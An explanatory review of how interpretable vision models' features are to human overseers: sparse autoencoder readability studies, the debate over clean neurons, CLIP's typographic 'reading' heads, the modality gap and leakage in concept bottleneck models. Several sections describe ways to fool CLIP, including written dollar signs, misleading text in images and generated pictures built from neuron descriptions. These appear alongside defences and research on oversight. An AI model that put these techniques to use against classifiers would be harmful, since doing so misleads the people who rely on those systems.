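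The features came from sparse autoencoders. To get comparable features from each model, the researchers took 559 ImageNet images, each from a different broad class, and found the three features that contributed most to a simple classifier's decision about each image. This gave 1,677 trials per model. Because some features came up for several images, the trials covered only 545 different features for CLIP and 1,305 for ViT-B.

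For each feature, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly, heatmaps showing where in each image it was active, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In the localizability task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. In the semanticity task, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Clicks are tricky to score fairly, because some features are active on a small spot and others across half the picture. Let *p* be the share of pixels in the new image's heatmap with values no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let *p*_μ be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

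$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5, and a click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1. Suppose a feature is active on a small spot, so that 90% of pixels are below the mean. A click at the 95th percentile then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.05/0.10) = 0.75. If the feature is spread out and only 60% of pixels are below the mean, a click at the same percentile scores about 0.94.

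Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but someone who clicked at random would usually average less: 0.75 − 0.5*p*_μ, which is 0.30 for the first feature and 0.45 for the second. So the score is, if anything, too low for features that are active in one spot. A more serious concern is that people don't click at random. The researchers chose features that mattered for classifying a picture, and many of these probably lie on its main object. The instructions warned participants about this, but someone who always clicked on the main object might still do fairly well without understanding the feature.

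### Captions made little difference

The table gives each model's median click score out of 100, and the plausibility and agreement of people's descriptions. Plausibility is CLIP's score for how well a description fits the parts of the images where the feature was most active. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature average 0.19 on this score. Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

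| Model | Trained on | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

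Training on captions did not make features noticeably easier to locate. CLIP and DINOv3 scored 0.1 points apart, and SigLIP and DINOv2 scored 0.4 points apart. CLIP and SigLIP, the two models trained on captions, differ by more than 8 points, so some other difference between them affects the score far more than captions do. Colin and colleagues also conclude that the presence or absence of captions does not explain why these four models scored below ViT-B.

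ViT-B's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a second method, ViT-B still came first with 73.8, followed by DINOv3 with 72.4 and CLIP with 72.2, but its lead over CLIP shrank from 6.3 points to 1.6. ViT-S fell behind both CLIP and DINOv3, and SigLIP dropped to 57.8, well below DINOv2's 64.9.

The results also depend somewhat on the sparse autoencoder. A second autoencoder, with a different random starting point, recovered about 80% of ViT-B's features but only half of CLIP's. For the recovered features alone, CLIP's click score fell to 76.4, SigLIP's rose to 74.3, and both label-trained models stayed ahead of the other four.

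Using CLIP to judge descriptions of its own features could bias the scores in its favor, so Colin and colleagues rescored the descriptions with six other image-text models. ViT-B scored higher than CLIP, SigLIP and both DINO models under all six. CLIP's small lead over the DINO models was less consistent. Under BLIP, one of the six, CLIP scored 0.316, below DINOv2 at 0.372 and DINOv3 at 0.370.

### Confident readers were often wrong

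People were most confident about DINOv2, the model whose features they were worst at locating and agreed on least. They were less confident than average about ViT-S, though their descriptions of its features were the most plausible. Overall, confidence correlated at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

The same thing happened with individual features. Some participants confidently gave a feature the wrong name, while others gave the right name but were unsure of it. Colin and colleagues add that earlier work had treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations, possibly because they look easy to name.

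Confidence in a wrong name should worry an overseer more than the low scores do. An overseer who knows that a feature is obscure can leave it out of a safety rule, but one who is sure of a wrong name will write the rule anyway. Unlike the researchers, overseers usually have no score that would reveal the mistake. They could test themselves in a similar way by predicting where a feature will be active in new images before looking.

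### What the readable features had in common

The best predictor of a model's scores was how tightly its features concentrated on one part of an image. Colin and colleagues measured this with the Hoyer index of each heatmap *x* with *n* pixels:

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

A heatmap with four pixels scores 1 if only one pixel is active, about 0.59 if two are equally active, and 0 if all four are. Across the six models, the average index had a correlation of 0.91 with the click scores, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. When a feature is active only on a dog's ear, people can point to the ear, but when it is active across a whole scene, they have to guess what the different regions share.

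The researchers judged plausibility using small crops, which would cut off a spread-out feature and could have produced part of this pattern. But scoring the descriptions against whole images gave nearly the same results. DINOv3 also fits the pattern, since its training explicitly encourages local features and it beat DINOv2 by almost 9 points on the click task.

The other predictor was agreement with people about broad categories. Models that matched the THINGS judgements more closely had more readable features, with correlations of about 0.85 for all three measures. A second set of judgements showed the same trend, but it was not significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as which of two butterflies looks more like a third, had no clear relationship with readability.

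Each of these correlations is based on six data points, so it has to exceed about 0.8 to pass the usual significance test, and Colin and colleagues tested more than two dozen correlations. They acknowledge that they can't easily separate the effect of focused features from that of broad agreement, since the same models may have both.

The small sample of six similarly sized models also weakens the paper's claim that readability is unrelated to capability. Plausibility correlated at −0.77 with how well a model could divide a scene into labelled regions. The correlation fell just short of significance (p = 0.072), but if it's real, more capable models are harder to read.

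### ImageNet and the meaning of a label

ImageNet may have given the label-trained models an advantage. It supplied the images for training the sparse autoencoders and selecting features, and a classifier of ImageNet's classes determined which features counted as important. ViT-S and ViT-B had already learned to sort those classes. If a ViT-B feature matters for recognising a mud turtle, it may be a turtle detector, which is easy to find in a picture of a turtle. CLIP learned from a much wider range of web images. Its features for posters or screenshots would rarely come up in this test, so we don't know whether people could read them.

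Colin and colleagues don't discuss this advantage, though they mention training data among several other factors that could affect readability. Repeating the tests on other photographs, with sparse autoencoders trained on those photographs, would show how much of ViT-B's lead remains. This objection applies less to the near-tie between CLIP and DINOv3, since neither learned to predict ImageNet's labels.

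The paper also uses "language supervision" only for CLIP and SigLIP. But class labels are words too, so the study compares models trained with one name per image, a caption per image, or no text. On this view, the most readable model also learned from language, through its class labels.

One possible explanation is that training on labels constrains a model's features more than training on captions does. ViT-B was trained to sort every image into one of a fixed set of categories, and the researchers took its features from just before it picks a category. A caption can mention almost anything, so training encouraged CLIP to encode many more properties but didn't require each one to have its own feature.

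ViT-B's readability may come more from training on human categories than from language, since a classifier would learn the same thing if every class had a meaningless code instead of a name.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the four other models have "superhuman" features, which work well but can't be readily understood by people. This is speculative, since a feature can also be hard to read because it poorly summarizes what the model does. They propose training models on people's odd-one-out choices, which would teach the models human groupings without captions.

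### The dispute over whether neurons were readable all along

Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders because most researchers believe that individual neurons mix unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief rests on misread evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a startup that studies the internals of AI models, and earlier helped write the paper on CLIP's multimodal neurons.

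The most famous tangled neuron, in the older image classifier Inception v1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign of superposition. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest summarising an MIT Technology Review article.

Early researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in Inception v1's last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools for examining it. He retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but still did not mix unrelated things.

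He explains much of the remaining mixing by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". This history explains the combination, but an overseer who named the neuron after its original pattern would be wrong about what it does now.

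Cammarata also gives early estimates for Qwen3-32B, a language model, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one includes. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons.

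The vision results are consistent with ViT-B's high score, since Inception v1 also learned from class labels. They don't show what captions contribute, because the retrained model wasn't trained on captions. They also concern whether a researcher can find a sensible explanation for a neuron. People confidently misread DINOv2, so such an explanation still needs testing on new images.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that superposition is unlikely in a transformer's neurons, partly because it would cause too much interference. But she expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The features in the study of six vision transformers came from layer outputs, which are part of that stream, so a tool such as a sparse autoencoder might still be necessary there.

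Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that the essay drew strong praise, including from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Other researchers were unconvinced. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

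Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them work together to produce an answer. Cammarata has said it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how large those combinations are in 23 language models. For each token (a word or part of a word), it kept only the most active neurons, switched off the rest, and found how many a model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token because the largest model has so many more neurons. Even with an accurate name for every neuron,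 an overseer would need some way to summarise hundreds of thousands of them to explain a single token.

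## What CLIP's features respond to beyond the words that name them

Neuron 1330 in CLIP responds to pictures of piggy banks and to the written string "$$$". OpenAI's researchers called it the finance neuron. They also found that forcing the neuron to activate can make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, and that writing dollar signs on the picture is enough to do this. The name accurately describes what activates the neuron, but it doesn't help an overseer predict this error.

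### Why captions teach a model to read

Text in a picture often predicts the caption. A photograph of a shop with "bakery" over the door probably has a caption that mentions a bakery. CLIP's loss rewards anything that helps pick out the right caption, and reading the sign is often easier than recognising the bread. The sign usually matches the shop, so training rarely teaches the model which to rely on when they conflict.

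A list of the images that most activate the finance neuron wouldn't reveal the problem. Piggy banks and dollar signs both fit the name, and the list doesn't show how the activation changes CLIP's answer when a picture also contains a dog. If the images came from a collection with little writing in it, a reader might wrongly name the neuron "piggy bank".

Short lists can also leave out some of what a neuron responds to. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured how each neuron affects CLIP's output through later layers' attention heads, the components that move information between parts of an image. They then described each neuron's effect as a weighted sum of text vectors, much as SpLiCE does for images. The descriptions for neuron 2914 included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, "yacht" and "cabriolet". They count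 cars and boats as unrelated concepts, and the mixture is clearer in the neuron's top 50 images than in its top ten. Most of these descriptions would also fit the name "luxury", but another, a Bullmastiff's neck folds, would not.

### The attention heads that read

CLIP models still confuse written words with the objects they name. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested five CLIP models on four sets of pictures containing misleading words. The models chose the written word for 31% to 53% of the pictures. Larger models did not reliably do better. On one set, the smallest model chose the written word 31% of the time and the second largest 46%.

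In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced the confusion to particular attention heads. They added misleading words to ImageNet photographs and trained two probes after every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. The probes read the class token, a vector in which CLIP's image encoder gathers information about the whole picture. Accuracy for objects rose gradually across the layers, while accuracy for words jumped in the second half of the network and ended above 99%.

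The researchers then ranked the heads by how much of their attention fell on the writing and switched them off one by one, leaving a head off only if that reduced the confusion. This required switching off at most 10.1% of a model's heads. The attack also weakened when they reduced these heads' attention to the picture and strengthened when they increased it, so the heads carry the writing into CLIP's answer.

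Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a sparse dictionary on each head's output to find the heads that respond to writing in images. In some heads, the images that activated a dictionary entry looked alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats. In others, the images shared only similar writing, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". The researchers used this lack of visual similarity to identify the heads that respond to writing, though a person comparing the pictures might dismiss such an entry as meaningless.

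The table shows the average accuracy of five CLIP models at naming the object. Defense-Prefix trains an extra token to add to the text prompt, without using the internals of the image encoder. The last two methods suppress attention heads. RTA-100 and Disentangling are sets of photographs of objects with misleading labels.

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
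| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% |
| Heads with visually dissimilar images | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% |

Here a description of a model's internals helped people correct the model. It also helped Hufe and colleagues correct a CLIP model that detects melanoma. Misleading text cut that model's accuracy by up to 22%, and suppressing the heads recovered most of the loss.

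The correction helped much less in larger systems that attach a language model to an image encoder. When Liu, Ye and colleagues switched off the reading heads, accuracy on pictures with misleading text rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points for Qwen3-VL models, 1.5 to 1.7 for Gemma3, and at most 0.2 for InternVL3.5. The misleading text may reach the language model through other heads.

Hufe and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell photographs with added words from the originals. It made no mistakes, but it had learned superficial signs of how the researchers added the words, and it ignored much of the real writing in the original photographs. A single attention head separated the two sets less well, scoring 0.887 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Many of its apparent mistakes, though, were original photographs with watermarks or copyright tags, so "responds to writing" is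 a more accurate label for the head than for the classifier, despite the head's lower score.

### San Francisco without a San Francisco neuron

CLIP can often recognise San Francisco in a photograph, and sometimes a neighbourhood such as Twin Peaks, although OpenAI's researchers never found a neuron for the city. They also tried and failed to trace the recognition to a combination of simpler concepts, such as "California" and "city".

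Overseers can't rely on naming to read the model here, because there is no single unit to name. Suppose an overseer wants to make sure that a model can't reveal where people took their photographs. If the overseer searched the neurons for place names and didn't find San Francisco, they would be falsely reassured.

An overseer might find the concept with a probe, or by comparing images with the text vector for "a photo taken in San Francisco", but only if they think to look for San Francisco.

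### Captions with the same words in a different order

In 2022, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether CLIP and similar models can distinguish who does what to whom. They gave each model a picture and two captions made of the same words, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP often did only a little better than guessing.

CLIP's loss lets the text encoder ignore word order because a model needs order only if a batch contains two captions that differ in nothing else. If a caption had exactly one reordered copy among CLIP's 400 million training pairs, the chance of both landing in the same 32,768-pair batch would be about 0.008% per pass through the data, or 0.26% over all 32 passes. An encoder that ignored word order would therefore have almost the same loss as one that used it. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) gives the same explanation,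 and adds that the failures may also reflect a limit of CLIP's design that more data wouldn't remove. Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed that adding reordered captions to the batches as wrong answers makes a model more sensitive to order.

The information may still be inside the model. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that CLIP ignores structure when it compares an image with a text, but that its image vectors and text vectors each preserve structure. If so, a probe on the image vector could recover which object is red and which is blue even when the similarity score doesn't reflect it.

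The caption closest to an image might have every noun right but the relation backwards, so someone who reads the image by that caption would mistake a man chasing a dog for "a dog chasing a man." SpLiCE can't fix this, since its lists of words have no order.

### The gap between images and words

Researchers call the separation between CLIP's image vectors and text vectors the modality gap, and usually measure it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. It seems odd that training leaves a gap, because the loss would be lowest if every image's vector exactly matched its caption's vector.

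But a model can get very close to that loss without closing the gap, because the loss depends only on the margin between right and wrong captions. CLIP's temperature falls from 0.07 to 0.01 during training. At 0.01, a margin of 0.10 makes the right caption e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as a wrong one. With one right and one wrong caption, the loss is then about 0.00005.

Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, trace the gap between image and caption embeddings to the start of training. The untrained encoders produce two tight, separate clusters, one for images and one for captions. In the paper's analysis, training first flattens each cluster along the line between them, then matches images to captions in the other directions, while preserving the distance between the clusters.

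But separate starting points can't be the whole explanation. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two encoders on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. The encoders started with identical weights, so their vectors overlapped at first, but at a temperature of 0.01 the vectors separated almost immediately. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) also attributes such separation to the part of the loss that pushes mismatched pairs apart.

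The gap doesn't by itself change which word is nearest to an image. If *y* is an image vector and *x* a word vector, moving every word by the same vector *v* gives

$$\lVert y-(x+v)\rVert^2=\lVert y-x\rVert^2+\lVert v\rVert^2+2\,v\cdot x-2\,v\cdot y$$

If *v* is perpendicular to every direction in which words differ, *v·x* is the same for every word, so all the distances change by the same amount and the nearest word stays nearest. In real models the gap is only roughly perpendicular to these directions, so Chowers and colleagues remove the part that isn't perpendicular before moving the words.

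The gap does make the nearest word less stable. When images are far from the words, a small shift in the word vectors can move the boundary between two answers a long way. In one example, CLIP recognised a dog when the choices were "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a frog", but chose the frog when the choices began "photograph of the". Rewording captions like this can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. Chowers and colleagues found that moving the words closer to the images made answers more stable under noise and rewording, without lowering accuracy on the original wording. Other ways of narrowing the gap don't always improve performance, according to *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026).

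An overseer who interprets an image by finding the words CLIP matches most closely to it should therefore try several wordings. If the closest match changes from "dog" to "frog" when the wording changes, neither name is reliable.

The gap also affects the features that sparse autoencoders find. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites earlier work in which most of the features found in CLIP's shared space were active only for images or only for text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found a similar split in SigLIP and two other models. A picture of a zebra and the word "zebra" may therefore activate different features, which weakens the argument that text can name CLIP's image features because images and text share a space. But part of the split may come from the type of autoencoder, since one that selects its features step by step found more features that respond to both images and text.

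### Whether finding the faults counts in favour of reading

Defenders of reading a model's internals can reply that doing so exposed some of these faults. OpenAI suggested in 2021 that its tools might help people catch problems in advance, and pointed to a "Middle East" neuron that was associated with terrorism. The finance neuron supports this reply well, because someone who knew only that CLIP could read might have tried writing "piggy bank" on a dog, but would have had less reason to try dollar signs.

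Gandelsman and colleagues tested the reply more directly by using their descriptions of neurons to fool CLIP. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, for example, they looked for words that the relevant neurons linked to deer. They then had an image generator draw dogs with the things those words named, but no deer. The table shows how many of 100 such pictures fooled CLIP, compared with pictures based on random neurons or on the words whose text vectors best separated the two classes.

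| Mistake | Relevant neurons | Random neurons | Closest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog as deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird as frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship as car | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship as truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse as car | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The neurons' descriptions predicted mistakes that the simpler methods mostly missed, so they captured something true and useful about the model. But most of the pictures still failed to fool CLIP, so the descriptions were a weak guide to how it would respond to any single picture.

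But the reply doesn't cover every fault. People noticed CLIP's knowledge of San Francisco by using the model, and they discovered its insensitivity to word order by testing it with captions. Researchers also knew about typographic attacks before they looked for the reading heads, so they could add words to pictures and see which heads responded. An overseer looking for an unknown fault wouldn't know what to add to the pictures.

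## Concept bottlenecks and what their named units carry

The designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concepts before training and train one unit for each, whereas people had to find names for CLIP's features afterward. This ties words to a model's internals more tightly than any other form of language supervision, so these models are a good place to check whether a named unit represents the concept it is named after.

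### Two stages joined by a list of concepts

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. Its first stage, usually a deep network, turns an image into a score for each of *k* concepts. Its second stage, usually a single linear layer, computes the answer from those scores alone. On CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs, the concepts are 112 attributes such as bill shape and body colour, and the answer is one of 200 species.

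Training uses one loss for the concepts and one for the answer:

$$L_C=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(c_j\mid x)\qquad\qquad L_Y=-\log p(y\mid x)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Engineers can train the second stage on the true concept labels, train it on the scores from an already trained first stage, or train both stages together on a weighted sum of the losses. In joint training, the loss for the answer also changes the concept scores.

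The design lets people correct the model by changing a concept's score. Suppose the second stage scores "cardinal" as 3 × red body − 2 × long bill. A cardinal in deep shade might get 0.2 for red body and 0.1 for long bill, which gives a total of 0.4, and lose to a species that totals 1.0. If a birdwatcher sets red body to 1, the cardinal's total rises to 2.8 and the answer becomes "cardinal". This correction makes sense only if the second stage also uses the "red body" score to represent a red body.

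### Leakage and how to measure it

Leakage is information in a concept score beyond what the concept's name means. It happens easily when scores can take any value between 0 and 1. For example, joint training might produce a "red" score of 0.91 for cardinals and 0.97 for scarlet tanagers. Both scores correctly indicate that the bird is red, but the second stage can use the difference to tell the species apart.

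The first demonstrations date from 2021, as Espinosa Zarlenga recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which show which pixels a score depends on, and found that a model can score a concept accurately without relying only on the features that belong to it. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores let the second stage pick up information about other concepts or about the answer. In the terms of information theory, a concept leaks information about the answer *Y* when

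$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

That is, the model's score *Ĉᵢ* tells you more about the answer than the true label *Cᵢ* does.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, turned this idea into a measure called LEAK. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train two simple classifiers to predict the answer from the first *ℓ* concepts, one using the true labels and the other using the model's scores. The gap is the second classifier's F1 score minus the first's. If scores for nearly irrelevant concepts predict the answer well, they must contain something extra. Averaging over every *ℓ* gives

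$$\text{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max(\text{gap}_\ell,0),\qquad Z=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

where *Z* rescales the result so that its maximum is 1. Suppose there are three concepts, the true labels give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model's scores give 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0, *Z* is 1/3, and LEAK is 0.40.

A LEAK of zero means only that the scores predict the answer no better than the true labels would, so the names could still be wrong. A unit named "red body" that really responds to forest backgrounds would pass, provided that backgrounds were no more informative than redness.

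### Concept labels from people and from other models

Few datasets come with expert labels for every concept, so later designs get the labels from other models. A language model such as GPT-3 lists concepts that would help to identify each class, and a model such as CLIP estimates how strongly each image shows them. Language therefore affects these designs through both the choice of concepts and the captions used to train CLIP.

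The designs differ in how they use these estimates. LaBo ("language in a bottle") feeds CLIP's similarity between the image and each phrase directly into the final layer. The label-free concept bottleneck model trains its first stage to reproduce the similarities. VLG-CBM instead uses Grounding DINO, a model that finds described objects in pictures, to mark each concept as present or absent and draw boxes around those present. Similarities are an unreliable substitute for labels because, given the modality gap, a small change in wording can change which phrase best matches an image.

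Debole and colleagues compared such labels with reliable ones on the datasets CUB, Shapes3d and CelebA. Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes, and the task is to spot a red pill-shaped object. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict gender from 39 other attributes. Every model received the experts' list of concepts, so a poor list can't explain the results. The table gives precision (roughly, how often a label was right) and recall (what share of the true labels the model found).

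| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA (a chatbot that accepts images) | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO came close to the experts on birds, but all three models did badly on coloured blocks. Their training data surely included words for colours and simple shapes, so Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial look of the images caused the poor results. An overseer therefore can't assume that a model will label simple concepts well.

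They then trained bottleneck models on each kind of label. Each cell below gives the F1 score on the task, the accuracy of the concept scores (area under the ROC curve, or AUC), and LEAK.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |
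| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 / 0.06 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.60 / 0.79 / 0.02 |

Task accuracy is a poor guide to concept quality. The label-free model identified the red pill almost as reliably as the expert-labelled one, though its concept scores were far worse. On CUB, the label-free model identified species better than VLG-CBM did, although its concept AUC was only 0.25, compared with 0.79 for VLG-CBM. On CelebA, all five models scored at least 0.95 on the task regardless of concept quality, so checking only their answers would not have revealed which ones had poor concepts.

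Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a value of 0.25, taken literally, would mean that the scores tend to rank negative examples above positive ones. Comparing models within a column is safer than interpreting any single AUC figure.

Expert labels didn't prevent leakage either. The expert-labelled model had a LEAK of 0.41 on CelebA, with the largest contributions from "big lips" and "bald". The low values on CUB offer limited reassurance, because a bird's true attributes already predict its species so well that the learned scores have little room to do better. The label-free model could therefore have a LEAK of 0.01 even if its concept scores barely matched their names.

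The original papers reported higher accuracy on CUB, but their models used up to ten thousand concepts from a language model instead of the experts' 112. Debole and colleagues suspect that a longer list lets more information through the bottleneck even when the concepts are meaningless.

### When the names drop out of the arithmetic

There is a mathematical reason to share that suspicion. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that both stages are linear in several recent designs, including the label-free one. Let *f(x)* be the vector that a pretrained image model computes for an image, *W_c* the matrix that turns it into concept scores, and *W_f* the matrix that turns the scores into answers. Then

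$$W_f W_c f(x)=W f(x),\qquad\text{where } W=W_fW_c$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear classifier that has no concepts in it. For a small case, take image vectors with two dimensions, two concepts and one class:

$$W_c=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_f=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_fW_c=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\end{bmatrix}$$

An image with the vector (3, 1) gets concept scores of 4 and 2, which add up to 6. The classifier [2, 0] gives the same total directly from the image vector. An explanation of the model's answer would credit 4 points to the first concept and 2 to the second. The answer would be the same whether we called the concepts "red wing" and "curved bill" or "magistrate" and "inheritance".

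In a real model, new names would change *W_c* because CLIP gives different phrases different scores, but the final layer can compensate. For example, if the new names produced the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), final weights of [2, −4] would again give [2, 0].

The final layer can reproduce a given classifier *W* exactly when every row of *W* is a weighted sum of the rows of *W_c*:

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{bmatrix}W_c\\W\end{bmatrix}=\operatorname{rank}(W_c)$$

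To reproduce every possible classifier, *W_c* must have rank *d*, the number of dimensions in the image vector, so the list needs at least *d* concepts. Tapli and colleagues mostly used ResNet-50, whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions, with lists of 4,751 relevant concepts or 2,500 random strings. Both lists are long enough, but length doesn't guarantee the rank. CLIP-style scores are dot products with CLIP's own image vector, so a least-squares fit to them can't give *W_c* a higher rank than the number of dimensions in that vector, which is 512 for a base CLIP model. But a classifier for 100 classes needs at most 100 directions, and it will do well if *W_c* preserves most of the information in those directions.

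The experiments support this. On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear bottleneck models scored over 85% whether their concepts were random strings such as "ukwnyhilecetox" or words from an article on Roman law. A linear model in the ablation tests scored 88.0%, and an ordinary linear classifier on the same image vectors scored 91.3%.

A penalty that leaves each class with only a few concepts should help, because it limits which rows the final layer can combine. In the small example, neither concept can produce [2, 0] alone, so a model limited to one concept could not form that classifier. Tapli and colleagues already trained their final layer with this kind of penalty, but it was evidently too weak.

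### What the non-linear repair achieves

Tapli and colleagues address this by making the concept stage non-linear, with two layers separated by a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. After this change, random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by roughly 25 points, to about 60%. They conclude that predictions now actually pass through the concepts.

That conclusion goes too far. The whole model now computes

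$$W_f W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 f(x))$$

and *W_f W₂* is once more a product of two matrices. The concept scores lie between them, so the names drop out just as before, except that the equivalent classifier now reads the hidden layer instead of the image vector. What has changed is the hidden layer. Training shapes it to predict the concept scores, and a layer that learns to predict scores for nonsense retains less about what is in the picture. The repair thus makes accuracy depend on the list of concepts. A drop in accuracy can warn an engineer that the list is unsuitable, but high accuracy doesn't show that any unit deserves its name. Even with nonsense for concepts, the model got about 60% right on a task where guessing would get 1%.

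The repair also lowers accuracy by about 6 points. To recover some of that accuracy, Tapli and colleagues trained the final layer to imitate an ordinary classifier, which raised the non-linear model's accuracy from 82.3% to about 85.5%. Imitating a classifier that never used concepts seems likely to encourage leakage, and they say these models still need checking for it.

They also propose checking a concept list before training by measuring whether each image activates a few concepts strongly, which gives low entropy, or many weakly, which gives high entropy. Lower is better, and the maximum for 100 concepts is 4.61. With SAIL, a model that matches images with text, relevant concepts scored 3.66 on ImageNet100 and Roman law concepts scored 4.50. With CLIP, the scores were almost identical, at 4.479 and 4.480. On the bird photographs, CLIP gave Roman law a better score (4.42) than the birds'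 own attributes (4.46). So the check depends heavily on which model computes the scores, and it fails with CLIP, which most of these designs use.

### The case for letting information leak

In a June 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals leaves out "scales", a model that knows only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. Concept frustration can help reveal such a gap, but somebody still has to fill it. Until then, a model can be accurate only if it gets the missing information some other way.

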